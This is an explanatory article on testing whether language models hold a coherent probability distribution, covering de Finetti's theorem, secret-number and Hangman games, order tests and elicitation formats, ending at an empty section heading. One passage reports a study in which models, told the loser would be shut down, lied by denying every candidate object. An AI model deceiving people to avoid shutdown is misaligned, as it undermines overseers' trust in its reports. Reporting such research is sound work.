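# Recovering a coherent belief state from systems that compute probabilities only on demand

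## Coherent probabilities and three ways of producing them

Large language models can give a probability for almost any event, such as a share price falling tomorrow or a drug trial succeeding. As far as anyone can tell, a model works out each probability when someone asks for it, rather than looking it up in a list. This is called "on-demand computation", and the probabilities it produces for different questions may not be consistent with each other.

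Recovering a coherent belief state from a system that computes probabilities only on demand means finding a single probability distribution that accounts for the system's answers and choices about some set of events at one time. Sometimes no such distribution exists, and the task is then to find a usable substitute. The problem is older than language models. Philosophers have long argued over whether people, with their limited memories, could have probabilities for everything they hold an opinion on, and the basic test for whether a set of probabilities is coherent dates from 1937.

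### Events, atoms and coherence

An event is something that either happens or does not, and to which someone can give a probability. Take two events about tomorrow: it is warm, and it rains. Between them they can tell apart four outcomes, and exactly one of the four will occur. These finest outcomes are the atoms. A joint distribution assigns a probability to every atom so that the total is 1, for example:

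| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| **Warm** | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| **Cold** | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The table determines the probability of every event built from the two. "Warm" covers the top row and has probability 0.60. "Rain" covers the left column and has probability 0.40. "Warm or rainy" covers three atoms and has probability 0.85.

A set of probabilities is coherent if at least one joint distribution could produce it, and there may be many that could. For example, suppose someone gives just two probabilities, 0.60 for warm weather and 0.40 for rain. These are coherent, and the probability that it is both warm and rainy could be anything from 0 to 0.40.

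Incoherence can be hard to spot by eye. Suppose a system gives 0.70 for warm, 0.60 for rain and 0.20 for both. Any two of these numbers are consistent with each other, but the three together are not. Warm and dry would have to be 0.50, and cold and rainy 0.40. Adding the 0.20 for warm and rainy makes 1.10, which leaves −0.10 for cold and dry. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, distinguish this failure, where a probability is forced outside the range from 0 to 1, from the simpler one where two ways of getting the same probability disagree, as when "warm and rainy" and "cold and rainy" do not add up to "rainy".

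Coherence is a weak requirement. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) points out that a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150% is coherent. Coherence also depends on which questions the forecaster is asked, because an additional question can expose a conflict among the answers but can never remove one.

The table for two events was small, but each further yes-or-no event doubles the number of atoms, so n events have 2ⁿ atoms. Because the probabilities must sum to 1, the last follows from the others, and a full joint distribution takes 2ⁿ − 1 numbers. Two events need 3, ten need 1,023 and thirty need more than a billion. Logical ties between the events can greatly reduce this number. Andrews and Sarkar asked models about fourteen events concerning a share's return on the next day, but they built all fourteen from four ranges of return,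 so three numbers would have been enough. The questions people can ask a chatbot are unlimited and mostly lack such ties, and no person or machine writes out the table for everything it can be asked.

The philosopher Gilbert Harman used this to argue against degrees of belief altogether. According to the reconstruction in *Harman's Hardness Arguments* (Millgram, 1991), revising n beliefs by the rules of probability would require the probabilities of 2ⁿ combinations of them, far too many to hold in memory, so belief must be all-or-nothing.

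### Stored, implicit or absent

Harman's argument succeeds only if having a probability means storing it separately in memory. Separate storage is one of three ways a system could produce its answers.

A system has a *stored distribution* if it holds the table of joint probabilities and answers by adding up the relevant entries. It has an *implicit distribution* if it holds no table and computes each answer when asked, but all the answers it would give fit one joint distribution. It has *no distribution* if no single joint distribution fits all its answers, for example because they change with the wording of a question or with what came before it.

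People hold some ordinary beliefs only implicitly, and Harman distinguished these from explicit beliefs. Staffel (2013), in *Can there be reasoning with degrees of belief?*, gives the example of someone with two siblings. In a sense, this person believes that they do not have 12,546 siblings, but it would be odd to suppose that they store this belief separately in memory. They infer it from "I have two" if the subject comes up.

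Probabilities can work the same way in a Bayesian network, a diagram of events that stores each event's probabilities given only the events that bear directly on it. Suppose a small network stores only five numbers. The probability of rain is 0.40. The bus is late with probability 0.50 if it rains and 0.20 if it does not. Ann misses her meeting with probability 0.60 if the bus is late and 0.10 if it is on time.

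Now someone asks how likely Ann is to miss the meeting. The answer is nowhere in the system, which has to work it out:

- The bus is late: 0.40 × 0.50 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.32
- Ann misses the meeting: 0.32 × 0.60 + 0.68 × 0.10 = 0.26

In separate queries, the same procedure gives 0.14 for "it rains and Ann misses the meeting" and 0.12 for "it stays dry and Ann misses the meeting". These add up to 0.26, the probability that Ann misses the meeting. The three events have eight atoms, and the network fixes the probability of each atom as a product of three of its numbers. Every answer is a sum of products from this same set of eight, so the answers cannot conflict, whatever the order or number of questions.

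The savings grow with the number of events. In a chain of ten events where each depends only on the one before, 19 numbers replace the 1,023 needed for the table. Millgram makes this point in reply to Harman, but he grants that a network in which every event depends directly on every other would be as unmanageable as the table. His reply establishes that compact, coherent procedures exist for some sets of events, but not that a given person or machine has one.

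A system can therefore compute probabilities on demand and still be coherent, but only if it calculates every answer exactly from the same underlying quantities. If the network instead estimated each answer with a fresh random simulation, its answers would be slightly inconsistent with one another, even though the distribution behind them was definite.

A system's answers alone don't show whether its distribution is stored or implicit. The network above could be multiplied out into its eight-row table, and the two would give identical answers to every question. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, make the general point using the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes and how it computes it. Marr's example was a cash register. A shopper can check that the total does not depend on the order of the items, but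 this is true of any machine that adds correctly, whatever its mechanism. Learning about the mechanism takes other evidence, such as response times, patterns of error or a look at the internals. The difference matters less to someone who only wants the distribution, because one exists in both cases.

If a system's answers are exact and they conflict, no single distribution produced them, but agreement doesn't prove that one did, because answers to further questions could still conflict. Tests on language models have mostly found conflicts. Ku and colleagues report 2024 work on GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, that used combinations of probabilities that must equal zero if the answers are coherent, such as P(A) + P(not A) − 1. GPT-4's results differed systematically from zero. Andrews and Sarkar found some incoherence in each of the fifteen models they tested on share returns, with a roughly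 hundredfold difference between the most and least coherent. Neither result proves that the models lack a definite underlying belief state. Ku and colleagues warn that a model may fail such a test because of the phrasing of the query or the method of evaluation.

### A distribution over strings

Language models do have one coherent distribution, by construction, and it is easy to mistake it for the one that matters here.

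A language model takes the text so far and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Tokens are words or pieces of words. A program picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws a special token that marks the end. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. If "Rain" has probability 0.5 as the first token, "likely" has 0.6 after "Rain", and the end marker has 0.9 after "Rain likely", the reply "Rain likely" has probability 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.27.

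The result is coherent because each step only divides up the probability assigned by the previous step. The first step splits a total of 1 among the possible first tokens, the next step splits each of those shares among the possible second tokens, and no probability is counted twice. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) notes that some probability can go to endless texts that never reach the end marker, which leaves finite texts with a total below 1. A limit on length prevents this.

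Young, Chen and You (2023), in *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models*, make the same point by counting. With a vocabulary of two tokens and texts of exactly three tokens, there are eight possible texts, so a distribution over them has seven free numbers. A left-to-right model supplies one number for the first token, two for the second (one for each possible first token) and four for the third, which makes seven. These are exactly as many as the distribution needs, so there are no extra numbers that could be inconsistent with the others. This holds however the model was trained, and even if it is untrained.

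Masked language models, by contrast, learn to fill in blanks using the text on both sides. In the same toy case, with only one blank at a time, they supply twelve probabilities, although seven are enough to specify a joint distribution. Nothing forces the twelve to be consistent, and in practice they aren't, so such a model lacks a single distribution even over texts. Young and colleagues gave UL2-20B, a masked model from Google, multiple-choice questions with the blanks arranged in different ways. On average, two arrangements led to different answers 14% of the time.

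Most of today's chatbots generate text from left to right, so each has an implicit probability distribution over strings (sequences of tokens). An untrained model that produces gibberish has one too, so we shouldn't expect this kind of coherence to reveal much about things like the weather.

### Why strings are not events

"It is true that it will rain" and "it is not false that it will rain" hold in exactly the same atoms, so they are one event, and a joint distribution gives them one probability. But they are different strings, so a coherent distribution over strings can give them different probabilities, as long as the total over all strings is 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* gives a human example. If Sophia believes to degree 0.55 that it will be sunny in Vienna tomorrow, but does not believe to degree 0.55 that it will not be not sunny,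 then her degrees of belief do not attach to propositions. A language model's token probabilities normally don't attach to propositions either.

The probability a model gives a sentence is the probability that this text comes next, which depends on many things besides whether the sentence is true. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, found conditions under which every model they tested, including Llama 3 and Gemma 2, did worse than chance at ranking unlikely events above impossible ones. The models gave higher probability to sentences like "the car was given a parking ticket by the brake" than to the same sentence ending in "the explorer". Newer models may well do better, but a model can make this mistake and still satisfy the chain rule.

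Even when a model has the facts right, it can give a wrong answer more probability than the correct one because the correct answer's share is split between synonyms. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, observed this with words such as "computer" and "PC", which draw on the same fixed supply of probability. The obvious fix is to add the synonyms' probabilities. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, describes a medical example in which one prompt gives "urgent review" 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15, while a reworded prompt with the same information gives them 0.20 and 0.40. The more probable phrase changes, but the sum stays at 0.60. Somebody still has to decide which phrases mean the same thing, since the model supplies no such list. The 0.60 is also only the probability that the model uses one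 of these phrases, which may differ from the probability that the patient's condition is urgent. In Dixon's example, checking the model's phrases against known cases might show that they correspond to a 0.51 probability of urgency.

Asking the model to state a probability doesn't guarantee coherent answers, because a stated probability such as "70%" is itself a piece of text. Suppose that, when asked for the chance of rain, a model writes "70%" with probability 0.5, "60%" with probability 0.3 and "80%" with probability 0.2. When asked for the chance that it stays dry, it writes "40%" with probability 0.6 and "50%" with probability 0.4. Each distribution over replies adds up to 1, and the chain rule is satisfied throughout. Yet the average replies are 69% for rain and 44% for dry, which add up to 113%. This can happen because the two questions are different contexts, and the probability laws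 for strings don't relate the replies in one context to the replies in the other.

A model's stated probabilities may still be coherent. Predicting text well takes some grasp of the events it describes, as Ku and colleagues note, so training could push a model towards answers that fit together. Finding out whether it has done so for a given model and set of events requires testing.

### De Finetti's theorem

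Bruno de Finetti's test for coherence treats each stated probability as a price. If the system gives rain a probability of 0.40, it will buy or sell, for 40 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. A Dutch book is a set of bets at these prices that loses the system money whatever happens. De Finetti proved that, for a finite set of events, the stated probabilities are coherent if and only if no Dutch book against them exists.

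De Finetti in fact used "coherent" for the betting property, and the theorem is what allows people to use the same word for having a joint distribution behind the numbers. (Textbooks often mean something else by "de Finetti's theorem", a result about sequences whose order does not matter. Vicig and Seidenfeld (2011), in *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision*, trace both ideas to the same paper of 1937.)

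The bets are a way to check whether the numbers are coherent, and nobody has to place them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains, someone with incoherent odds can decline to bet, and a bookmaker who took the other side of every bet would give them a sure gain. So a Dutch book doesn't predict that the system will lose money, and it leaves open whether the prices express anything the system believes.

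Andrews and Sarkar stress that the theorem's check uses only the stated probabilities and the logical relations between the events. This makes it useful for testing a language model, because the tester doesn't need to know how the events turned out and can check a forecast about 2040 as readily as one about tomorrow.

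## Testing whether anything is settled before the question is asked

De Finetti's theorem applies to any finished list of probabilities, whether the system had a definite view before anyone asked or put each answer together on the spot. Researchers have tried to tell these two cases apart with parlour games, checking whether a language model is keeping a secret when its output indicates that it is.

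### Thinking of a number

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, told models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without revealing it. After a fixed line in which the model agreed that it had done so, they asked one yes-or-no question, such as whether the number was 7. They asked each question in a new conversation and ran 200 trials for each of the ten numbers.

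If the model picks a number from 1 to 10 before the question is asked and then answers honestly, its ten probabilities of "yes" must sum to 1. It says yes to "Is it 7?" exactly when it has picked 7, so its probability of saying yes is p₇, the probability that it picks 7. The same holds for the other nine numbers. The model always picks exactly one number, so p₁ + p₂ + … + p₁₀ = 1, even if it favours some numbers over others.

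For most of the 17 models, the sum of the yes rates was far from 1. Seven never said yes to any number, so their sums were 0, and four more had sums within 0.05 of 0. The sum was 0.64 for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and 1.195 for the largest Llama 3.1 model. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had a sum of 1.085, mostly from saying yes to 7 (60.5% of the time), 6 (20%) and 8 (12.5%). With 200 trials per number, the standard error of that sum is about 0.06, so it is consistent with 1. The May and November 2024 versions of GPT-4o both had sums of 0.

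Huang and colleagues suggest that the models judge each question separately. Any particular guess is probably wrong, so a model that always gives the most likely reply says "no" all ten times. A more charitable reading of the zeros is that the model has picked nothing. In that case "no" is true every time, and the ten answers are coherent once we add an eleventh atom for "no number picked". The false statement would then be the model's earlier one, that it had thought of a number.

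Sums well above 1 have no such excuse. The August GPT-4o produced several when the researchers changed the range:

| Numbers from 1 to | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sum of "yes" probabilities** | 0 | 2.18 | 1.60 | 0.92 | 2.03 | 1.09 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.01 |

When the model had three numbers to choose from, it said yes to each one 73% of the time on average. No distribution over three numbers allows this, because the probabilities add up to 219% instead of 100%, so the good result with ten numbers looks like luck.

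Even if the ten probabilities summed to exactly 1, that wouldn't show that the system had picked a number before the question. Suppose it picks nothing, and when someone asks "Is it 7?", it calculates that a typical player would pick 7 with probability 0.3 and says yes with that probability. The ten probabilities still sum to 1 as long as the system takes them all from the same distribution. A sum other than 1 would be evidence that the system isn't using a single distribution over the ten numbers.

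There is a direct argument that the language models hadn't chosen a number before the question. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) points out that a model with fixed weights computes everything from the text so far. If that text is the same in every trial, the model's state before the question is too, so it can't contain a 7 in some trials and a 4 in others. The replies vary only because the program draws them at random. The argument still allows for a favourite number that is the same every time. When Huang and colleagues turned the randomness down almost to zero, the August GPT-4o said yes to 7 in 89.5% of trials and rarely to any other number.

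### Keeping a secret for several turns

A longer game gives the model more chances to contradict itself. In the yes-no game of Huang and colleagues, the model pretends to have picked an object and answers questions that compare the object with others, such as whether it is heavier than an elephant. The model fails when no object on the researchers' list of 60 fits all its answers, and passes if it gets through 250 questions. Over 200 games, GPT-4o lasted about 75 questions on average and passed 13.5% of the time. The smaller GPT-4o mini lasted about 41 and never passed.

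In a control experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o at every step which object it had picked. It still passed only 21% of games, and only 27.5% when they also gave it the correct rankings of all the objects. The researchers attribute the contradictions to the model's lack of a secretly chosen object, but most must have another cause, such as mistakes in comparing objects or confusion over a long conversation.

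Consistent answers also do not show that the model had picked something. In *Multi-Turn Puzzles*, Badola, Simon and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini 2.0 models answer the questions in Twenty Questions, using a supplied list of 80 to 100 nouns. The models avoided contradiction in 82.5% to 95.5% of games, depending on their size. A player can do this without choosing a word, by checking that each new answer leaves at least one word possible. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) described chatbots as playing this way. When the human gives up, the chatbot generates an object that fits all its earlier answers, and it might name a different one on another run.

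To test whether a model has settled on an answer before being asked for it, a tester can copy the conversation and ask a different question in each copy. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) had models host the word-guessing game, in which the host picks a secret word and shows where each guessed letter occurs. After four turns, they split the conversation into branches and asked the model to reveal its word in one of them. In the others, they asked it to confirm or deny five candidates: the revealed word and four others that fitted the letters so far. A consistent host would confirm only the word it revealed.

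The four models they tested, from OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Alibaba's Qwen3 families, write private reasoning text before each reply. Chat services normally discard this text after every turn, so a word that the model writes there is gone by the next guess. The researchers ran 50 games in each condition, first discarding the reasoning text and then keeping it:

| Consistent games of Hangman | Reasoning discarded | Reasoning kept |
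|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2% | 94% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12% | 82% |
| Qwen3 32B | 4% | 94% |
| Qwen3 235B | 12% | 98% |

A short private note that the model rewrote each turn worked about as well as keeping the reasoning for three of the four models. The results were less clear in a second game, where the model played a patient with a hidden illness. Keeping the reasoning raised Qwen3 32B's score only from 12% to 16%.

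Baldelli and colleagues also prove that a model can't play properly from the public conversation alone. Suppose the board shows _AT, only BAT and CAT are still possible, and the player guesses C. A host who picked CAT must fill in the letter, and a host who picked BAT must refuse. The model sees the same text in both cases, so it fills in the letter with the same probability and can't always be right in both. The proof applies only to secrets that vary from game to game, so it wouldn't cover a model whose weights made it pick CAT every time.

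The researchers saw the same failure in ChatGPT running GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models have replaced these, but a more capable model won't fix this failure if the software still discards the model's notes.

Private reasoning can also produce consistent answers without any earlier choice. In a third experiment, Huang and colleagues had models imagine four numbers and follow a magician's routine of moving, setting aside and discarding them. The models then had to name the last number left and the one set aside, which the routine guarantees are equal. Without reasoning text, most models gave matching numbers less than 6% of the time, and the best did so 26% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 did so in all 150 trials. But the researchers had scripted the model's replies to the earlier steps, so R1 could have picked four numbers and run through the whole routine in its reasoning after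 the final question.

In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) told models to pick one of ten numbers for a guessing game. After each turn, they asked the model which number it had picked, using a separate copy of the conversation. GPT-4o's answer changed on 43% of turns. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's changed on 100% of turns, or 71% with reasoning. The researchers describe this as drift in an internal belief.

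Shkolnikov replies that there was no belief to drift, because each side question prompts the model to choose again. He tested this on two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. When he told them to choose secretly from ten options, their later answers were spread over all ten. When he wrote into the text that the secret choice was option 8, they assigned that option about 99.9% probability, and the drift almost vanished. The models could stick to a secret choice written into the text, but telling them to make one had not produced it.

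All these games assume that the players are honest. Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026), in *Lying to Win*, had models write down their chosen object in every reply, then copied the conversation and asked about each remaining candidate. Under neutral instructions, none of the three models denied every candidate. When the instructions said the loser would be shut down, Qwen-3-235B denied them all in 42% of games and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 27%, while GPT-4o never did. A model can therefore deny every candidate even when its choice is written in the conversation.

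### Changing the order

Order tests check whether a set of answers is consistent with a single joint distribution. The probability that two events both happen is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first, and this product should be the same whichever event we call first.

In the small network from earlier, rain has probability 0.40 and the bus is late with probability 0.50 if it rains, so the probability of both is 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20. The overall probability of a late bus is 0.32, and the probability of rain given a late bus is 0.625, so the product is again 0.20. A less consistent system might give 0.50 for the probability of rain given a late bus. It would then get 0.16 starting from the bus and 0.20 starting from the rain, and no joint distribution would fit its four answers.

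Wagner, Slavutsky and Abend ran this check on text in *CONTESTS* (2024). They blanked out two neighbouring words and computed the probability of the original pair twice, once filling in the left word first and once the right. They tested 18 models on Wikipedia text and on news stories published after the models were trained. The two orders gave systematically different values for all 18 models on Wikipedia and for 16 on the news. The other two news results are only weak evidence that the orders agree, because the statistical test looked for a consistent bias towards one order, and large differences in opposite directions can cancel out.

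Seven of the models were masked models, which need not have a single distribution over texts. The other eleven, including Llama 2, generate text from left to right and do have one, but they still failed because of how the test was set up. A left-to-right model can't fill a blank directly, so Wagner and colleagues gave it the text with an instruction to supply the missing word. The two orders required different prompts, so the chain rule doesn't require the two results to agree. Some models may also have handled the task badly. The chat versions of Llama 2 ranked the true words much lower than the other models did.

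The question is more pressing for diffusion language models, a newer kind that starts from blanks and can fill them in any order. *Decoding in Order-Agnostic Language Models* (2026) notes that if such a model had one joint distribution, the product of its probabilities for a given text would be the same for every order. If its probabilities are incompatible, each order has its own distribution, which *Path-Dependent Denoising* (2026) calls a "pseudo-joint". The order then affects which text the model produces, and a sentence has no single probability until someone chooses an order.

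A model may fail an order test because of how its beliefs were measured. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses probes, small classifiers that read a quantity from a model's internal activations, to estimate joint probabilities for pairs of statements. One probe was trained on pairs written as "x and P", and a second on pairs written as "P and x". The two wordings describe the same event, but the conditional probabilities changed, by amounts that varied widely across models and subjects. The paper attributes the change to the choice of wording and warns against inferring that the model's beliefs depend on order.

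### Adding imaginary data

A third kind of test concerns how a model learns from examples. Suppose two of the first three patients in a drug trial have recovered. A Bayesian forecaster starts with probabilities for the possible recovery rates and revises them by the rules of conditional probability as results come in. If the forecaster initially considered all recovery rates equally likely, the probability that the next patient recovers is (recoveries + 1) / (patients + 2), which is 3/5 or 0.60.

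Now the forecaster makes up a fourth patient, using its own forecast:

- With probability 0.60 the imaginary patient recovers, and the forecast for the next one rises to 4/6, or about 0.67.
- With probability 0.40 the imaginary patient does not recover, and the forecast falls to 3/6, or 0.50.

On average the new forecast is 0.60 × 4/6 + 0.40 × 3/6 = 0.60, the same as before. The average should not change, because an invented patient carries no information about the drug. Mathematicians call a quantity a martingale if its expected next value always equals its present value. A system whose forecast moved to 0.80 after an imaginary recovery and 0.50 after an imaginary failure would fail the test, because its average forecast would rise eight points, to 0.68, without any real data.

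*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) applies this test to models that are now old, from Llama 2 and Mistral 7B to GPT-4. In one experiment, the models saw 50 results from a biased coin and generated more. Over the next 25 results, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian forecaster, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over the next 100, they drifted outside it more often. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on made-up medical records.

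The long runs are less informative because, as Falck and colleagues acknowledge, any approximate method sometimes errs, and the errors add up. A 1% chance of going astray at each step becomes a 63% chance of doing so at least once over 100 steps.

A model can fail in these ways even though its distribution over strings is coherent. By the chain rule, averaging the fifth patient's probability of recovery over everything the model might write for the fourth always gives the probability the model assigned to the fifth patient at the start. The model's mistake is to treat the fifth patient differently from the fourth, although nothing distinguishes them. The test is therefore fair only where order carries no information. It would be unfair for daily temperatures in spring, for example, because they ought to drift upwards.

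Later work found a milder problem on ordinary questions. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with the earlier answers left in the context. The average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. *Position* (2025), which argues for neural networks trained specifically to make Bayesian predictions, reports that even these networks' predictions drift slightly over the first few steps.

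Kim and colleagues suggest that the model has a true belief state that it fails to reach at once, and they use repeated answering to reach it. But the probabilities would also level off if the model were simply continuing the pattern of its earlier answers. On a set of commonsense questions, Llama's top answer was right 50% of the time after repeated answering, compared with 78% when the researchers simply asked. That drop would be odd if the settled distribution were what the model had believed all along.

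The martingale idea also applies to a model that reasons its way to a probability. A Bayesian who puts an event at 70% can't expect further thought to raise the figure, since otherwise it should be higher already. *Martingale Score* (2025) tests this across many questions by checking whether the change in a model's probability can be predicted from its starting value. If high probabilities tend to rise and low ones to fall, the reasoning is entrenching the model's initial view.

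### Secrets and opinions

A model that can't keep a pretended secret may still have stable views about the world. Someone could copy a conversation a hundred times, ask for the capital of France in each copy and get "Paris" every time, because the answer comes from the model's weights and doesn't depend on an earlier turn. In the number game, the model has to make an arbitrary choice and then store it, but a chat without private notes has nowhere to store it. Shkolnikov, who is sceptical about the secrets, accepts that a model's activations may contain something like beliefs.

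The same text always puts the model in the same state, so the model always gives the same probabilities for what comes next. This rules out a secret that varies while the text stays the same, but it supports the idea that the model's opinions are settled in advance. The weights are fixed before anyone types a question, and in that sense they already determine every probability the model will give, whether or not those probabilities are coherent.

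## Choosing the events and the form of the questions

Even if a model's weights determine every probability it would give, a tester sees only its answers to the questions they ask. The choice of events determines whether those answers could conflict, and the form of the questions determines what the answers measure.

### Events that can conflict

Suppose a system assigns a probability of 0.30 to rain in Lima on Sunday, 0.60 to a rise in a certain share price and 0.80 to the success of a drug trial. These events are logically unrelated, so all eight combinations of outcomes are possible. Multiplying the probabilities as if the events were independent gives a joint distribution that fits all three answers, with 0.30 × 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.144 for all three happening. This works for any three numbers between 0 and 1, so these questions can't show whether the system is incoherent.

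A football match makes a better test. It ends in a home win, a draw or an away win, so the three probabilities must sum to 1. A system that gives 0.45, 0.30 and 0.35 is incoherent because these sum to 1.10. More questions about the match add checks without adding atoms. For example, "the home side does not win" and "the match is a draw or an away win" describe the same event, whose probability must be 1 minus that of a home win.

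In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) built a set of this kind from 160 short texts, each with three possible labels. For a medical abstract, the labels were that the evidence supports answering the research question "yes", supports answering "no", or is inconclusive. For each label, they asked whether it applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two applied. They then asked a multiple-choice question about which label was right. These ten questions produce twelve probabilities, although two numbers are enough to specify a distribution over three labels.

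Having at least three outcomes matters because a pair of opposites can hide a distortion. A system that hedges by moving every probability halfway towards 50% turns 90% and 10% into 70% and 30%, which still sum to 100%. But it turns 80%, 10% and 10% into 65%, 30% and 30%, which sum to 125%.

Nested events give a looser test. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked whether Nvidia's share price would close below $150 on any day in 2026, then below $140, and so on down to $100. A close below $140 is also a close below $150, so coherent probabilities can't rise as the threshold falls. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro broke this rule by giving 80% for $150 and 90% for $140, but any answer from 0 to 80% for $140 would have passed.

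The logical relations between events also have to be exact, and loopholes are easy to miss. Filbry and colleagues paired two questions as opposites, whether Elon Musk would "be removed" as Tesla's chief executive before 2027 and whether he would still hold the job on January 1. He could also resign, so a coherent forecaster could give the two less than 100% in total. They also treated courts "blocking" a set of postal-ballot restrictions as the same event as courts "striking down" them. A court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so Qwen 2.5's answers of 70% and 60% may not conflict.

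Finally, the events should be uncertain. A model that is nearly sure of something will give it a probability near 1 and its negation a probability near 0, which leaves little room for their sum to differ from 1. Li and colleagues found this in Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text. When Jev gave a label a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the sum of its probabilities for the label and its negation differed from 1 by 0.142 on average. When it gave a label less than 0.1 or more than 0.9, the average difference was 0.018.

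### Four kinds of number

A tester can collect at least four different numbers about the same event.

In the simplest form of question, the tester asks for a probability and the model states a number between 0 and 1. Because that number is sampled text, it is best to average several replies or to weight each possible reply by its token probability. Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, give an example in which the next token is 95 with probability 0.803, 90 with probability 0.179, and otherwise one of three other numbers. The weighted average is 94.

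A tester can calculate the probability of a "yes" answer from the model's next-token distribution, though not every company provides access to it. The tester asks a yes-or-no question, adds up the probabilities of tokens such as "yes" and "Yes", and divides by the total for all the "yes" and "no" tokens. If the "yes" tokens have a total probability of 0.60, the "no" tokens 0.20 and all other tokens 0.20, the result is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75.

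Measuring the frequency of an answer requires no such access. The tester asks the yes-or-no question in, say, 100 new conversations and counts the replies. If the model answers without reasoning first, the frequency estimates the token probability, with a standard error of up to 5 percentage points for 100 replies. This requires a sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random the replies are, of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, token probabilities of 0.60 for "yes" and 0.40 for "no" would produce "yes" about 69% of the time. If the model reasons first, the frequency also reflects how often its reasoning leads to each answer.

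The fourth number is the price at which the model accepts a bet. The tester offers a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens and varies the price. For a buyer who gives the event probability p, a ticket at price q has an expected gain of p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q = p − q, so a buyer who cares only about expected gain accepts any price below p. If the model buys at 40 cents and refuses at 45, its probability is between 0.40 and 0.45. A cautious model might buy only below 40 cents and sell only above 50, and its choices would give a range. Filbry and colleagues report Dutch books against language models, but they collected stated probabilities and offered no bets.

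These numbers can differ even for an ideal forecaster. If it gives rain a probability of 0.30, it states "30%" and pays up to 30 cents for the ticket. But when asked "Will it rain?", it may say "no" every time, because "no" is the better guess. Its token probability and frequency for "yes" would then be close to 0. Those two numbers measure how the model answers the question, which need not match the probability it gives the event.

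Li and colleagues compared two of the forms on Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, with its reasoning switched off. The table covers 480 pairs of questions. In each pair, one question was whether a label applied and the other was whether it did not, so the two probabilities should sum to 1.

| | Average sum | Average miss | "Yes" to both | "No" to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, token probabilities | 0.74 | 0.293 | 4 | 196 |
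| Qwen, stated probabilities | 1.05 | 0.122 | 47 | 10 |
| Jev | 1.05 | 0.064 | 31 | 1 |

The two forms gave opposite errors in the same model, so at least part of the incoherence comes from how the researchers obtained the numbers. Guessing the likelier reply can't explain all of Qwen's token probabilities either. A model that did this would answer "no" to each of three labels that are all less likely than not, but "yes" when asked whether one of those labels does *not* apply. Qwen often answered "no" to that question too.

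The stated probabilities had a different weakness, in that they were too coarse to show small differences between events. Qwen used only eight distinct values in 960 answers, and 70% of the answers were either 0.05 or 0.95.

Multiple-choice questions need separate treatment because the probabilities of their options automatically sum to 1. Jev's multiple-choice probability for a label differed from its yes-or-no probability by 0.09 on average, so probabilities from the two formats shouldn't go into the same set. One can test the multiple-choice format itself by merging options. *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (2026) does this with models that make decisions about images, comparing the probability of a merged option with the sum of its members' probabilities in the original question.

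More elaborate ways of asking for a stated probability may not help much. Freedman and Toni had GPT-4o generate claims that are neither clearly true nor clearly false, such as that left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ than right-handed people, and kept 517 of them after removing near-duplicates and unsuitable ones. They paired each claim with its negation, a more specific version and a more general one. They tested seven models, now old, in three ways:

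- Direct prompting asked for a percentage.
- Chain-of-thought prompting added "Let's think step by step".
- An argumentative method had the model write arguments for and against the claim and rate their strength, and a formula combined the ratings.

The method of eliciting probabilities made little difference. The probabilities of a claim and its negation summed to less than 90% or more than 110% in 72% of pairs with direct prompting, 73% with chain-of-thought and 71% with arguments. For GPT-4o, the figures were 59%, 56% and 61%, and weighting the five most likely numbers by their token probabilities gave 58%.

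Freedman and Toni's results for specific and general claims look worse than they should because they counted equal probabilities as failures. The models gave the more specific claim a lower probability only about 58% of the time, but two events can have slightly different probabilities that both round to 60%, so a coherent forecaster who rounds could fail this test. Freedman and Toni also invited the models to give "moderate probabilities" when unsure, and comparing a claim with its negation can't detect that kind of hedging.

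### Separate sessions or one conversation

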